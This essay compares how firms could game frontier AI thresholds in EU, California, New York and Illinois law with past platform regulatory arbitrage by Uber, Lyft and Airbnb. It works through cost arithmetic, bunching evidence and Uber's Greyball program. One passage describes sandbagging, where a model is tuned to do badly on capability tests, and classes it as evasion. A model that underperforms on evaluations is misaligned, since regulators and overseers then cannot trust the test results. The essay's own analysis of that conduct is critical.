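# What platform regulatory arbitrage predicts about firms gaming frontier AI thresholds

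## The AI thresholds and the platform disputes

Frontier AI laws place extra duties on the companies that build the most powerful general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed such laws since 2024, and members of the US Congress have proposed several more. The drafters wanted to cover only a small number of developers, so each law sets a threshold above which the extra duties apply.

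A legal threshold gives companies a reason to stay on the side with lighter rules. Ride-hailing, delivery and home-rental platforms spent about fifteen years doing so. Uber carried passengers for money while maintaining that taxi law did not apply to it, and Airbnb filled apartments with short-stay guests on a similar argument about hotels. Lawyers call this regulatory arbitrage, which means arranging an activity so that a lighter rule applies while its substance stays the same. AI developers could similarly stop a training run just short of the legal threshold, put a model in a subsidiary with little revenue, or keep their strongest model for internal use because some duties begin only on release. How likely they are to do so depends on what counts toward the thresholds in AI laws and on how the platforms fared with similar legal boundaries.

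### Compute and training

An AI model of this kind consists of a huge number of adjustable values, called weights. Training is the process of adjusting them, which takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. One arithmetic operation by a computer is a FLOP (floating-point operation), and the total that a developer spends on training is the model's training compute. FLOPS, with a final S, measures a chip's speed in operations per second. Legislators write training compute in powers of ten, such as 10^25 FLOP, which is a 1 followed by 25 zeros. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, manages around 400 trillion useful operations a second in a large training run, so a cluster of 16,000 passes 10^25 FLOP in about 18 days and 10^26 in about six months. At mid-2026 rental prices of roughly three dollars per chip-hour, the longer run costs a little over $200 million.

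In pretraining, the first stage, the developer adjusts the model's weights so that it gets better at predicting what comes next in a vast body of text and other data. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers once used nearly all their compute for pretraining but have moved a growing share to reinforcement learning. The American state laws count the compute used in both stages.

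### Four laws and their lines

Four enacted laws set a threshold for frontier models. The EU AI Act's operative wording is in the European Commission's *Article 51* and *Article 101*. GovBuddy's *SB 53* reproduces the California statute. New York State Senate bill S. 8828 rewrote the state's RAISE Act (the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act). The newest text is the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

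| Law | Threshold and who it covers | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP: providers of general-purpose models that the law then presumes to have high-impact capabilities. The Commission can designate other models. | Notify the Commission; evaluate the model; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 2 August 2025; Commission enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
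| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 FLOP: all "frontier developers". Above $500 million in annual revenue: "large frontier developers" | All: transparency report with each new model; incident reports within 15 days. Large: publish and follow a safety framework; send the state summaries of risk from internal use | $1 million per violation, large developers only | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | The same two lines, for models developed, deployed or operating in the state | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours. Large: also file a disclosure statement and share the regulator's costs | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one, large developers only | 1 January 2027 |
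| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | The same two lines | As in New York. Large: also hire an independent auditor every year | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one, large developers only | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |

In Europe, the legal test in Article 51 is whether a model has "high impact capabilities". The law presumes that a model trained on more than 10^25 FLOP has them unless the firm proves otherwise. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative, or after a warning from its scientific panel, so a strong model trained on 9 × 10^24 FLOP can still be covered. The Commission must amend the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary. A provider has two weeks to notify the Commission, and under the wording in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 52 AI Act*, that period can start before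 the model is finished, once the provider knows that it will meet the test.

Every provider of a general-purpose model in the EU must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Systemic-risk status adds the duties in *Article 55*, which include adversarial testing, meaning deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave. The Commission could do little to enforce these duties in their first year, because it gained its powers to demand documents, inspect models and impose fines only on 2 August 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The maximum fine rises with the company's turnover and is €600 million for a developer with a turnover of €20 billion.

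California's SB 53 sets a compute line and a revenue line, and the revenue line matters more for a company's costs. Any developer that trains a model on more than 10^26 FLOP must publish a short transparency report and tell the state about critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone. But the law's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A start-up that has raised billions and sells little could pass the compute line and face no civil penalty for failing to file its reports, although its employees could still sue over retaliation against whistleblowers. A company cannot use a subsidiary to get under the revenue line, because the law also counts the revenue of affiliates, defined as companies under common control.

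SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026), and Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* links to a working portal for incident reports. The legislature expected the law's definitions to age, so the state's Department of Technology must recommend any needed changes each year, starting no later than 1 January 2027. It has to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A compute threshold does well on the first two criteria but worse on verification. Shen and Lim's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* plots leading models against the California threshold using figures from Epoch AI, a research group that often has to estimate what developers do not publish.

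New York ended up with nearly the same law as California after amending its original act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an agreed amendment on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the legislature replaced a compute-based definition of "large" developer with California's revenue figure and cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept a 72-hour limit for incident reports and gave a new office in its Department of Financial Services power to write further rules. It also exempted universities doing academic research.

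Illinois became the first state to require a yearly outside audit of compliance when Governor JB Pritzker signed its act on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor and developer may hold no financial interest in each other, the auditor's fee may not depend on the findings, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats the three state laws as a de facto national standard because the leading developers operate in all three states. If that is right, a developer gains little by moving an office to Texas.

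The three states mostly require disclosure. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. Disclosure rules also keep the burden of being above the threshold fairly low. A $1 million penalty is 0.2 per cent of the revenue at which a developer becomes "large" and is negligible for the biggest companies, so the publicity and paperwork probably matter more to them than the fine. The EU requires more, and from more companies. A model trained on 5 × 10^25 FLOP falls under the EU's presumption but outside all three state laws, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* concludes that the EU regime also covers more kinds of risk and harm than any American state's.

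### What Congress might add

Federal law had no binding threshold for frontier models in early December 2026. CSIS notes that an executive order of June 2026 set up only a voluntary scheme, in which companies give the government access to their models before release. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares three proposals in Congress that would go further. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

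Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. The July 2026 version would have let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's training, internal use or release after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

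Requiring approval before release would give developers a stronger reason to stay below a threshold. Under SB 53, a developer publishes its report on the day of release and does not have to wait for approval. Under the MONITOR Act, it would have to wait for a decision while its competitors released their models, and a delay of some months could cost a leading developer far more than any state fine.

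### Three platform disputes

When ride-hailing began, most large cities limited the number of taxis, set their fares and vetted their drivers. A yellow cab in New York needed a medallion, a transferable permit. There were about 13,000 medallions, and at the peak in 2014 one sold for more than $1 million. Uber, which began carrying passengers in San Francisco in 2010, called itself a technology company whose app connected riders with independent drivers. In New York it still needed licences, so it used those for pre-booked cars, which had lighter requirements and, at the time, no cap. Medallions later lost more than three quarters of their peak value, and many drivers who had borrowed to buy one could not repay the loan.

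The second dispute was over whether drivers, and the couriers who delivered food and groceries, were employees or independent contractors. American employers must pay their employees a minimum wage and overtime and contribute to unemployment insurance, but they owe independent contractors almost none of this. Uber, Lyft, DoorDash and similar companies said that their workers were self-employed and chose their own hours. In New Jersey alone, the labour department billed Uber about $650 million in 2019 for unpaid insurance contributions, interest and penalties, and Uber settled in 2022 for $100 million.

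Airbnb's dispute was over housing and hotel law. Cities regulate homes and hotels differently through zoning, fire codes and hotel taxes, and since 2011 New York State has barred residents of most apartment buildings from renting out a whole flat for less than thirty days. Airbnb described itself as an online marketplace where hosts offered the lodging and were responsible for its legality. In 2014 the state's attorney general examined several years of Airbnb's New York City bookings and found that 72 per cent of the private rentals appeared to break the law. Those rentals had brought in about $304 million, and Airbnb had earned almost $40 million in fees on them.

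These disputes involved three kinds of legal line, and AI law uses all three. Some were numbers, such as the cap on medallions or New York's thirty days. The equivalents in AI law are the FLOP figures and the $500 million. Others were definitions. Companies argued over whether words like "employee" or "transport company" applied to them, and AI developers may argue similarly over "frontier model", "developer" and "deploy". The rest were judgements that a regulator or court made from the facts of a case, such as how closely Uber controlled its drivers. The Commission makes such a judgement when it designates a model for its capabilities. The American state laws also require one, because a large developer's safety framework must define the capabilities that would make a model dangerous, but there the developer judges its own model.

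## Regulatory arbitrage, evasion and the arithmetic of a threshold

A model may be listed below the 10^26 FLOP threshold because its developer limited training to qualify for lighter rules, had no use for a bigger model, or trained past the threshold and misreported the total. Only the first is regulatory arbitrage, but outsiders see the same listing in all three cases.

### Arbitrage, evasion and defiance

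The term "regulatory arbitrage" borrows from finance, where arbitrage means profiting from a price difference between two equivalent things. Murray (2026), in *The Offshore Origins of Regulatory Arbitrage*, traces its spread from debates about offshore finance during the deregulation era. The tax scholar Victor Fleischer gave it a widely used definition in 2010. His abstract, reprinted in TaxProf Blog's *Fleischer* (2010), describes parties who exploit a gap between the economics of a deal and its legal treatment, restructuring the deal to cut regulatory costs "without unduly altering the underlying economics". Fleischer's example is a company that would run best as a Delaware corporation but incorporates in Bermuda to save tax.

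*Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits* (Pollman, 2019) applies the idea to technology companies and borrows a distinction between two forms. In jurisdictional arbitrage, a company exploits differences between places. Before the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018, Facebook rewrote its terms so that its American headquarters, instead of its Irish office, handled the data of 1.5 billion users. In categorical arbitrage, a company stays where it is but moves into a different legal class. The internet radio company Pandora bought an ordinary radio station to claim the lower music royalties that broadcasters paid. A compute threshold is open to categorical arbitrage because a developer can change a model's class without moving anything.

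Evasion means breaking a rule that applies and hiding the breach. A developer that trained a model on 2 × 10^26 FLOP and recorded 9 × 10^25 would be evading SB 53. Open defiance involves no concealment. The scooter company Bird, for example, openly put its vehicles on the streets of cities whose laws prohibited them or didn't address them, and officials sent it cease-and-desist letters.

Firms often defy a law as one step in a plan to change it. *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Pollman and Barry, 2017) uses its title to describe a line of business that depends in large part on getting the law changed. Tesla, for example, needed new laws from the start because it wanted to sell cars directly to buyers, and many American states required manufacturers to sell through dealers. A footnote in the article's earlier draft (Barry and Pollman, 2016) distinguishes this from arbitrage, in which a firm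 changes the form of a transaction but keeps its substance. A regulatory entrepreneur instead goes into business under serious legal uncertainty. A regulator's credible promise not to enforce the old law is worth as much to such a company as a formal amendment.

A single company can use several of these strategies. On Pollman's reading, Uber arbitraged employment law and "entrepreneured" taxi law. It could credibly argue that its drivers were contractors, so it could design its contracts around the existing rule. Taxi laws varied by city, but most ruled out its service. Operating only in the few cities that allowed it would have left Uber too small to attract the investment it wanted, so it set out to change the laws. Similarly, an AI company that campaigns for a higher threshold is using a different strategy from one that stops training at 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP, although both want fewer duties.

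### Avoision and the counterfactual test

The legal scholar Leo Katz coined the word "avoision" in 1996 for conduct that could pass for either lawful avoidance or illegal evasion. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) applies it to the EU AI Act with a three-part test. To qualify, conduct must comply with the letter of the law, go against its intent, and make economic sense for the company, for instance by saving compliance costs. The paper sorts these strategies into three tiers by which part of the law the company targets.

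| Tier | Earlier example | Possible version under the EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Scope: escape the law altogether | Seed producers altered crops with radiation and chemicals, which kept them outside EU rules on genetically modified organisms | Pass a model's output to a person outside the EU, then argue that only that person's decision reaches Europe |
| Exemptions: qualify for a carve-out | Japan killed about 330 whales a year under an exemption for scientific research | Label commercial work as research, or call a model open source while withholding what others need to use it |
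| Categories: move to a class with fewer duties | Chrysler designed a small car in 2001 that counted as a light truck under American environmental rules | Keep training compute below 10^25 FLOP, or pick benchmarks on which a model looks weak |

Frontier thresholds belong to the category tier. The right-hand column mostly contains predictions. Yew and colleagues found little documented avoision of the Act, which was still new, and relied on the older cases to show that companies behave this way.

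Sandbagging, one of their examples of avoision, doesn't meet their own test for it. A developer that sandbags tunes a model to do badly on a capability test, which they compare with Volkswagen's use of software to cut its cars' emissions during official testing. That software was illegal, and Volkswagen pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States in 2017. A developer that answered a Commission request with results from a deliberately weakened model would be supplying misleading information, for which Article 101 of the AI Act allows fines. That is evasion, and calling it avoision makes it sound more defensible than it is.

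A company that trains a small model because small models are cheaper is harder to classify. Suppose it wants a model to sort customer emails and settles on 5 × 10^24 FLOP to keep its bills down. It complies with the letter of the AI Act and saves money. If the model turned out to be as capable as models above the threshold, the result would also run against the Act's purpose, and the company would meet all three parts of the test. Yew and colleagues list small models among the ways of gaming the FLOP count, but this company chose its model's size without considering the threshold.

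One way to tell the two situations apart is to ask whether the company would have done the same thing without the rule. The email company would have, but a developer that planned a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP and stopped at 9.9 × 10^24 after talking to its lawyers would not have. Evidence can come from planning documents, the timing of a change, or what the company does in places without the rule. Facebook's change of terms is an easy case because it came just before the new law and changed little except which law applied. Uber's use of contractors is a mixed case. It saved Uber the cost of employing people, but many drivers also wanted to choose their own hours, and Uber would probably have hired some of them as contractors under any law.

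A legislature checking whether its threshold still catches the most capable models should count the email company's model as a miss, whatever the company's motive, and consider changing the threshold. Motive does matter for prediction, because only companies that are responding to a rule will change course when the rule changes. It also matters in court, because many anti-avoidance laws depend on a transaction's purpose.

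### Greyball

Uber openly began carrying passengers in Portland, Oregon, without a permit in December 2014, and the city promptly sent a cease-and-desist letter and sued. But Uber concealed how it treated the city's inspectors, who gathered evidence by ordering rides through the app. Its Greyball program used data from the app and other sources to identify them. Tagged users saw a fake version of the app and could not get a ride. On 5 December a city official tried to hail a car from a concert hall four times in half an hour, and all four drivers cancelled.

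Portland learned why Uber had denied certain ride requests only in March 2017, when the *New York Times* described the company's Greyball software. According to the Portland Bureau of Transportation's *Greyball Audit Report* (2017), Uber then admitted that it had tagged 17 accounts and denied 29 ride requests from three people between 5 and 19 December 2014. The city identified 16 of the accounts as belonging to government officials. Uber left the tags in place until 24 April 2015, the day its permit began.

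The bureau also checked whether Uber or its rival Lyft had done anything similar afterwards. Its inspectors hail some cars through the app and walk up to others in a waiting lot at the airport, where the company cannot choose which driver they meet. If Uber had been sending its best drivers to known inspectors, the cars hailed by app would have done better. The results did not differ markedly, though the bureau noted that this does not prove nothing happened. An AI regulator could similarly test a model both through the developer's own service and on machines the developer does not control.

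It is unclear how common such software was elsewhere. The bureau sent questions to 60 other agencies, and 17 replied. Seven of them had suspected a ride-hailing company of using it, and four said they had evidence. Agencies with a suspicion were probably more likely to reply.

Portland imposed no fines or other penalties, according to Reuters' *Portland Says Uber Used Dirty Tricks to Dodge a Lot of Its Regulators* (2017). The bureau recommended changing the city code so that anyone who deceives officials faces a fine or the loss of a permit. The US Justice Department opened a criminal investigation, according to the news site Firstpost. The heaviest consequence came in London, Uber's most valuable European market, where the company had not been accused of using Greyball to evade regulators. In September 2017 the city's transport authority refused to renew Uber's licence, and gave as one reason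 that companies in the Uber group had done so elsewhere. Pollman recounts that Uber won the licence back on appeal in 2018, for a shorter term than usual, after it agreed to new managers in London and an independent board to oversee its British business.

Greyball was evasion, although Uber could offer a defence. The tool was part of a wider program for excluding people who misused the service, Uber's general counsel had approved it, and the London authority accepted that it had legitimate uses. The defence fails the counterfactual test. In a city with no taxi law, Uber would still have wanted to block abusive riders, but it would have had no reason to block 16 officials in Portland. Uber also maintained that taxi rules did not fit its service, but a company confident of that argument could let inspectors ride and make its case in court.

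### When staying under a threshold pays

A company that expects to cross a threshold can compare the cost of crossing with the cost of staying under. If it crosses, it pays B, which covers paperwork, delay and lost sales. If it stays under, it pays K to change whatever the law measures. There is also some chance, q, that a regulator or court will reclassify the company anyway, and then it owes B after all plus a penalty, F. The expected cost of staying under is therefore K + q(B + F). That is less than B when

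(1 − q)B > K + qF

The left side is the saving multiplied by the chance of keeping it. Setting q to zero gives Fleischer's condition that arbitrage is rational when the regulatory savings exceed the extra transaction costs.

K is the value a developer loses by shrinking a training run, minus what it saves on computing. If the saving is larger than the loss, K is negative, and the developer would have chosen the smaller run without any rule. The email company is in this position. The choice counts as arbitrage only if K is positive and the inequality holds.

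The three illustrative cases below use q = 0.2 and F = $1 million, the most California can fine a large developer for one violation.

| Case | B | K | Expected saving, (1 − q)B | Expected cost, K + qF | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrink a training run to escape a disclosure law | $5m | $200m | $4m | $200.2m | No |
| Relabel a new model as an update to escape the same law | $5m | $0.1m | $4m | $0.3m | Yes |
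| Shrink a training run to escape a release ban or long approval | $500m | $200m | $400m | $200.2m | Yes |

No sensible developer would give up a much better model to avoid writing reports under a disclosure law, but relabeling a model is easier. California requires a transparency report for a new or substantially modified model, so a developer could avoid the report by describing a new model as a minor update. Uber and Lyft made a similarly easy change when they locked drivers out of their apps to improve a figure in New York's pay formula. A developer that wouldn't shrink a training run to avoid reports might well do so to escape an approval requirement like the MONITOR Act's.

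B is the least certain part of the calculation. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that complying with the EU AI Act could cost up to €400,000 for some AI systems and models and add as much as 17 per cent to development costs. If B were only $0.4 million, relabelling would save an expected $0.32 million and cost $0.30 million, so it would barely pay. They also quote the Act's top fine of 7 per cent of global revenue, but that fine applies to banned uses of AI, not to general-purpose models.

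Larger fines help deter relabelling. With q at 0.2 and B at $5 million, relabelling stops being profitable once F passes $19.5 million. The $30 million that New York's original act allowed for repeat violations would have been enough, but the $3 million in the amended act is not. Fines are much less effective in the approval case, where F would have to reach $1 billion. Raising q works better there, because a higher chance of reclassification both reduces the expected saving and makes the penalty more likely. Shrinking the run stops being profitable when q reaches about 60 per cent. The European Commission's power to designate models below its compute line raises q, because a developer that trims its run may pay K and still be covered.

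Arbitrage is less common than the number of legal gaps would suggest, and Fleischer and Pollman both try to explain why. Fleischer names five constraints: legal, professional, ethical and political constraints, and transaction costs. The legal constraints are mainly anti-avoidance rules, which raise q. He thought lawyers' professional and ethical scruples had little effect in practice. Transaction costs are part of K, and they can be technical as well as financial. The designers of Gnutella built a network that nobody owned or controlled, to avoid the kind of legal trouble that brought down the music-sharing service Napster. The design protected them from liability, but the service had problems with stability and performance. A developer that spread its training over many small sites to hide the total compute might have similar technical problems.

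Of the three limits Pollman adds, she develops social licence the most, meaning the public's willingness to let a company operate. It made the real penalty F for Uber much larger than any statutory fine, since Portland charged nothing and London took away the company's licence. But social licence only works if the public notices what a company is doing. Riders could see Uber's cars, whereas almost nobody outside an AI developer can tell that a training run stopped early, so social licence probably restrains threshold arbitrage less than it restrained Uber.

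Pollman's next limit is that laws come in bundles with other things a company wants. Technology companies stay in expensive, heavily taxed California because the engineers and investors are there, and one unwelcome statute rarely outweighs that. This raises K for moving away but not for relabelling. Her last limit is that a company may do better to get the law changed than to work around it. The inequality compares only two choices, so it overstates how much arbitrage to expect from companies with good lobbyists.

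### Bunching

When many companies or people make this calculation about the same line, their choices can show up in statistics as bunching, an unusual cluster just on the side with lighter rules and a gap on the other. Economists developed a way to measure it with tax data. Emmanuel Saez (2010) looked at incomes around the points where American tax rates change. If nobody responded to the tax, the number of people at each income would vary smoothly, so he compared the count near each point with the counts on either side and treated the excess as a response. He found a clear cluster at the income where a tax credit for low earners reaches its maximum, but only among the self-employed and not among employees, whose wages are reported by their employers. Saez concluded that tax evasion could account for the pattern.

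Saez studied kinks, where the tax rate on each further dollar changes. Henrik Kleven and Mazhar Waseem (2013) studied notches in Pakistan's income tax, where earning slightly more raised the tax on a person's whole income. Just above a notch is a range of incomes where a person would take home more by earning less. Kleven and Waseem found large, sharp clusters of taxpayers below the notches, but most taxpayers in that range had stayed there. The number who stayed shows how common it is for people not to notice a threshold or to be unable to adjust their income precisely.

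French employment law is a well-known example among companies. Once a firm reached 50 employees, it had to set up a works council, share profits with staff and prepare a formal plan before large redundancies. *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported in 2012 that France had 2.4 times as many companies with 49 employees as with 50. Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen (2016) estimated from data on French firms from 1995 to 2007 that the rules were equivalent to a 2.3 per cent tax on labour. Some of the cluster just below 50 may be due to misreporting, because Nila Ceci-Renaud and Paul-Antoine Chevalier (2010) found a much fainter break at 50 in payroll records than in tax returns, where firms state their own headcount. The cluster alone therefore cannot show whether firms hired fewer people, which would be arbitrage, or declared fewer, which would be evasion.

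AI thresholds are notches, because one FLOP over 10^26 brings the whole of B. A chart of models by training compute should therefore show a cluster below the line and a gap above it. The width of the gap would depend on the law. A run of 10^26 FLOP costs a little over $200 million, so cutting 10^24 FLOP saves about $2 million. If, again only for illustration, each such cut also makes the finished model worth $3 million less, K is $1 million for every 10^24 FLOP by which the planned run exceeds the line. With q and F as before, a disclosure law with a B of $5 million would lead developers to shrink runs planned at up to about 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP. An approval rule with a B of $500 million would lead them to shrink runs planned at up to about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

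The narrower gap would be almost impossible to find. French researchers had exact headcounts for many thousands of firms, while only a few models come near a compute threshold each year, and outsiders often have to estimate their training compute. An estimate that may be wrong by a factor of two cannot reveal a gap of 4 per cent, though it could reveal the wide gap produced by an approval rule. Developers might also plan a run of 10^25 FLOP simply because it is a round number. Researchers could guard against this by checking whether runs clustered at that figure before the law, and whether they cluster at round figures that have no legal meaning.

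Relabelling would not appear on such a chart, because the developer changes nothing about the training. Release notes would instead list fewer new models and more updates after a law took effect. A researcher could compare how much test scores rose with each "update" before and after that date.

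## Numerical limits on platforms

Only a few companies face an AI threshold, which makes bunching hard to find. New York City's minimum pay rule for ride-hailing drivers applied to even fewer, since by 2024 only Uber and Lyft were large enough. The evidence that they changed the number the rule depends on comes from the city's data and the companies' own explanations.

### New York's pay formula

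The rule took effect in February 2019, after a study for the Taxi and Limousine Commission (TLC), the agency that licenses taxis and hired cars, found that 85 per cent of drivers earned less than the equivalent of a $15 minimum wage. As contractors, the drivers had no ordinary right to a minimum wage. They were paid only while carrying a passenger, not while waiting for a request or driving to the pick-up. The TLC decided that the companies should make up for this unpaid time by paying more for each trip.

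The New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Notice of Promulgation* (2023) sets out the calculation. The original rates were $0.631 a mile, to cover the car, fuel, maintenance and insurance, and $0.287 a minute, which comes to $17.22 an hour. The company adds the two amounts for a trip and divides the total by the utilization rate, which is the time drivers spend carrying passengers as a share of all the time they are logged in to the apps. The TLC's sample trip is 7.5 miles long and takes 30 minutes. At a utilization rate of 58 per cent, the driver must receive at least

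(7.5 × $0.631 + 30 × $0.287) ÷ 0.58 = $13.34 ÷ 0.58 = $23.00

A lower rate makes the same trip more expensive for the company.

| Utilization rate | Minimum pay for the sample trip | Increase over 58% |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | $23.00 | |
| 53% | $25.17 | 9.4% |
| 50% | $26.69 | 16% |

The formula was meant to encourage the companies to keep drivers busy. The 2018 study predicted that they would do this mainly by taking on fewer new drivers, but also by offering more shared rides, which fill more of a driver's time. Shared rides instead fell by about 95 per cent after the rule took effect.

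In 2023 the TLC decided to credit the companies with 58 per cent as long as the industry's actual rate for the calendar year was at least 53 per cent. If the rate fell below 53 per cent, the actual rate would apply for a year from the following March. The TLC had first proposed a floor of 56 per cent but lowered it after companies and drivers asked for less pressure to restrict access to the apps.

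The lower floor was easier to stay above, but falling below it cost more. Slipping just under a 56 per cent floor would have raised minimum pay by about 3.6 per cent, because the divisor would have dropped from 58 to 56. With the TLC's floor of 53 per cent, the jump was 9.4 per cent, which created a notch like those in Pakistan's income tax.

### The 2024 lockouts

The companies had little margin. In the first eight months of 2023, Uber's drivers had a passenger 57.4 per cent of the time and Lyft's less than half the time, and the industry rate was 54.8 per cent, according to the trade newsletter AutoMarketplace (2023). In 2024 the industry rate began to fall below 53 per cent.

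Uber responded in May 2024 by shutting drivers out of its app when demand was low. Bloomberg News' *Uber is locking out NYC drivers mid-shift to lower minimum pay* (2024) describes lockouts without warning that could last more than an hour. One full-time driver was shut out four or five times a day and said that earnings for a ten-hour shift had fallen from at least $300 to $170. In mid-June Lyft told its drivers that it would soon have to do the same.

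A driver shut out in the middle of a shift was still at work in any ordinary sense, but the waiting time was no longer counted in the calculation. Suppose drivers log 2 million hours in a year and carry passengers for 1.04 million of them, a utilization rate of 52 per cent. Removing 38,000 idle hours, less than 2 per cent of the total, raises the rate to 53 per cent. The companies would then avoid an 11.5 per cent rise in minimum pay on every trip for the following year.

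The measured rate did rise. By the end of August the TLC's public data showed 53 per cent for the year to date, according to a letter to the mayor from the New York Taxi Workers Alliance (2024), a drivers' union. The TLC's chair, David Do, told the City Council the following March that the companies had pushed the rate back over the floor to avoid paying drivers more (citymeetings.nyc, *Driver lockouts and proposed rule changes*, 2025).

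The city first responded with a deal. In July 2024 Uber agreed to end its lockouts by early September, Lyft agreed to raise its own rate to 50 per cent, and both agreed to stop taking on new drivers, according to Do's *Testimony of Chair and Commissioner David Do* (2024). Bloomberg Law's *Uber and Lyft Strike NYC Deal to Scale Back Driver Lockouts* (2024) reports that officials dropped a threat to impose new pay rules in return. Uber kept its promise, but Lyft was still locking drivers out in December. The union had predicted this, because the quickest way for Lyft to reach 50 per cent was to lock out more drivers. It also argued that the two competitors had illegally agreed to hold down wages.

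Estimates of the money at stake vary widely. The city's comptroller, Brad Lander, who had sponsored the pay law and was running for mayor, said the companies could deprive drivers of more than $1 billion a year (New York City Comptroller's *Comptroller Lander & Taxi Workers Alliance Demand an End* (2024)). The same day, Bloomberg put the companies' saving at "tens if not hundreds of millions" (Lung (2024), in *NYC Comptroller Urges New Rules to End Rideshare Lockouts*).

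A rough calculation supports the lower estimate. Uber and Lyft completed about 18 million trips in August 2024, or about 216 million a year at that pace. The sample trip paid about $27.69 at 2024 rates, and a utilization rate just below the floor would have added about $2.60. If every trip were as long as the sample, the companies would have owed about $560 million more over a year. The extra amount would have reached $1 billion only if the true utilization rate had been slightly under 50 per cent.

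Drivers also lost income during the lockouts, and here too the evidence conflicts. Another drivers' group, the Independent Drivers Guild, surveyed more than 5,000 drivers, and 67 per cent reported losing at least $5,000 between late May and early December 2024 (West Hawaii Today's *Uber and Lyft found a loophole in a driver pay law* (2024), reprinting the *New York Times*). Uber pointed to city data showing that full-time drivers' overall pay was higher in every month from May to October than a year earlier. The survey probably attracted the drivers who had lost most, and the city's figure may miss some of them, since a driver locked out for enough hours might no longer count as full-time.

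### The companies' account

Both companies blamed the pay rule for the lockouts. Josh Gold of Uber told the City Council that the company had warned since 2018 that the rule would lead to restricted access (citymeetings.nyc's *Driver lockouts and TLC's utilization rule* (2024)). He called the rule "fundamentally flawed" and said that dozens of other places set minimum pay without relying heavily on utilization. He also objected that the TLC used an industry-wide average, although the original study had proposed a separate rate for each company. Under a shared rate, Uber had to compensate for Lyft's idle drivers. If Lyft's drivers account for a quarter of all logged-in hours and have a passenger for 45 per cent of that time, Uber's must have one for almost 56 per cent of theirs to bring the industry average up to 53 per cent.

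Lyft called the formula "broken" and said it favoured Uber. The company told NY1, a local news channel, that each time Uber restricted its drivers, Lyft had to follow or risk penalties. Drivers shut out of Uber's app switched to Lyft's, where many waited without work and lowered Lyft's rate. The TLC later acknowledged this "race to the bottom".

Uber's complaint about the average was fair. The TLC had intended to move to company-specific rates after the first year, but the pandemic intervened, and in 2023 the agency kept a single rate. The average explains why a fairly busy company had to act, but not why it chose lockouts over hiring fewer drivers. Do testified that the companies kept adding drivers, whereas Bloomberg News reported that Uber had frozen new sign-ups in April 2023 and started a waiting list. The city had also added to the surplus of drivers by issuing new licences for electric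 cars in late 2023 and early 2024.

The lockouts are a clear case of regulatory arbitrage. They complied with the rule as written but undercut its purpose, and the companies themselves said the lockouts would not have happened without it. A lawyer for the Taxi Workers Alliance compared them to a boss "punching you out while you're still at work", but a boss who did that would be falsifying a record, which is evasion. Uber didn't need to falsify anything, because the rule counted time logged in to the app as working time and Uber decided who could log in.

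### The repair

The TLC adopted a new rule in June 2025, effective 1 August (New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission, *Notice of Promulgation*, 2025). Its most important change is that the utilization rate no longer resets automatically each year. The TLC will publish the actual rate but can change the rate in the pay formula only through a new rule, with public comment. A lockout this year therefore no longer guarantees the companies lower pay rates next year.

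The TLC also replaced the 58 per cent credit with two rates. It divides the per-minute part of drivers' pay by 53.3 per cent and the per-mile part by 68.5 per cent, the share of miles that drivers travel with a passenger. Both figures come from May 2023 to April 2024, the last twelve months before the lockouts, so the companies did not benefit from the data they had distorted.

The new rule set the minimum pay for the sample trip at $29.07, 5 per cent more than in 2024. Nearly all of that increase came from higher per-mile and per-minute rates. With the two new percentages applied to the 2024 rates, the trip would have paid almost exactly the $27.69 it paid with the 58 per cent credit. In comments included in the New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Proposed Rules* (2025), the National Employment Law Project, a workers' advocacy group, noted that the separate distance rate might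 reduce pay but supported it as a way to discourage lockouts.

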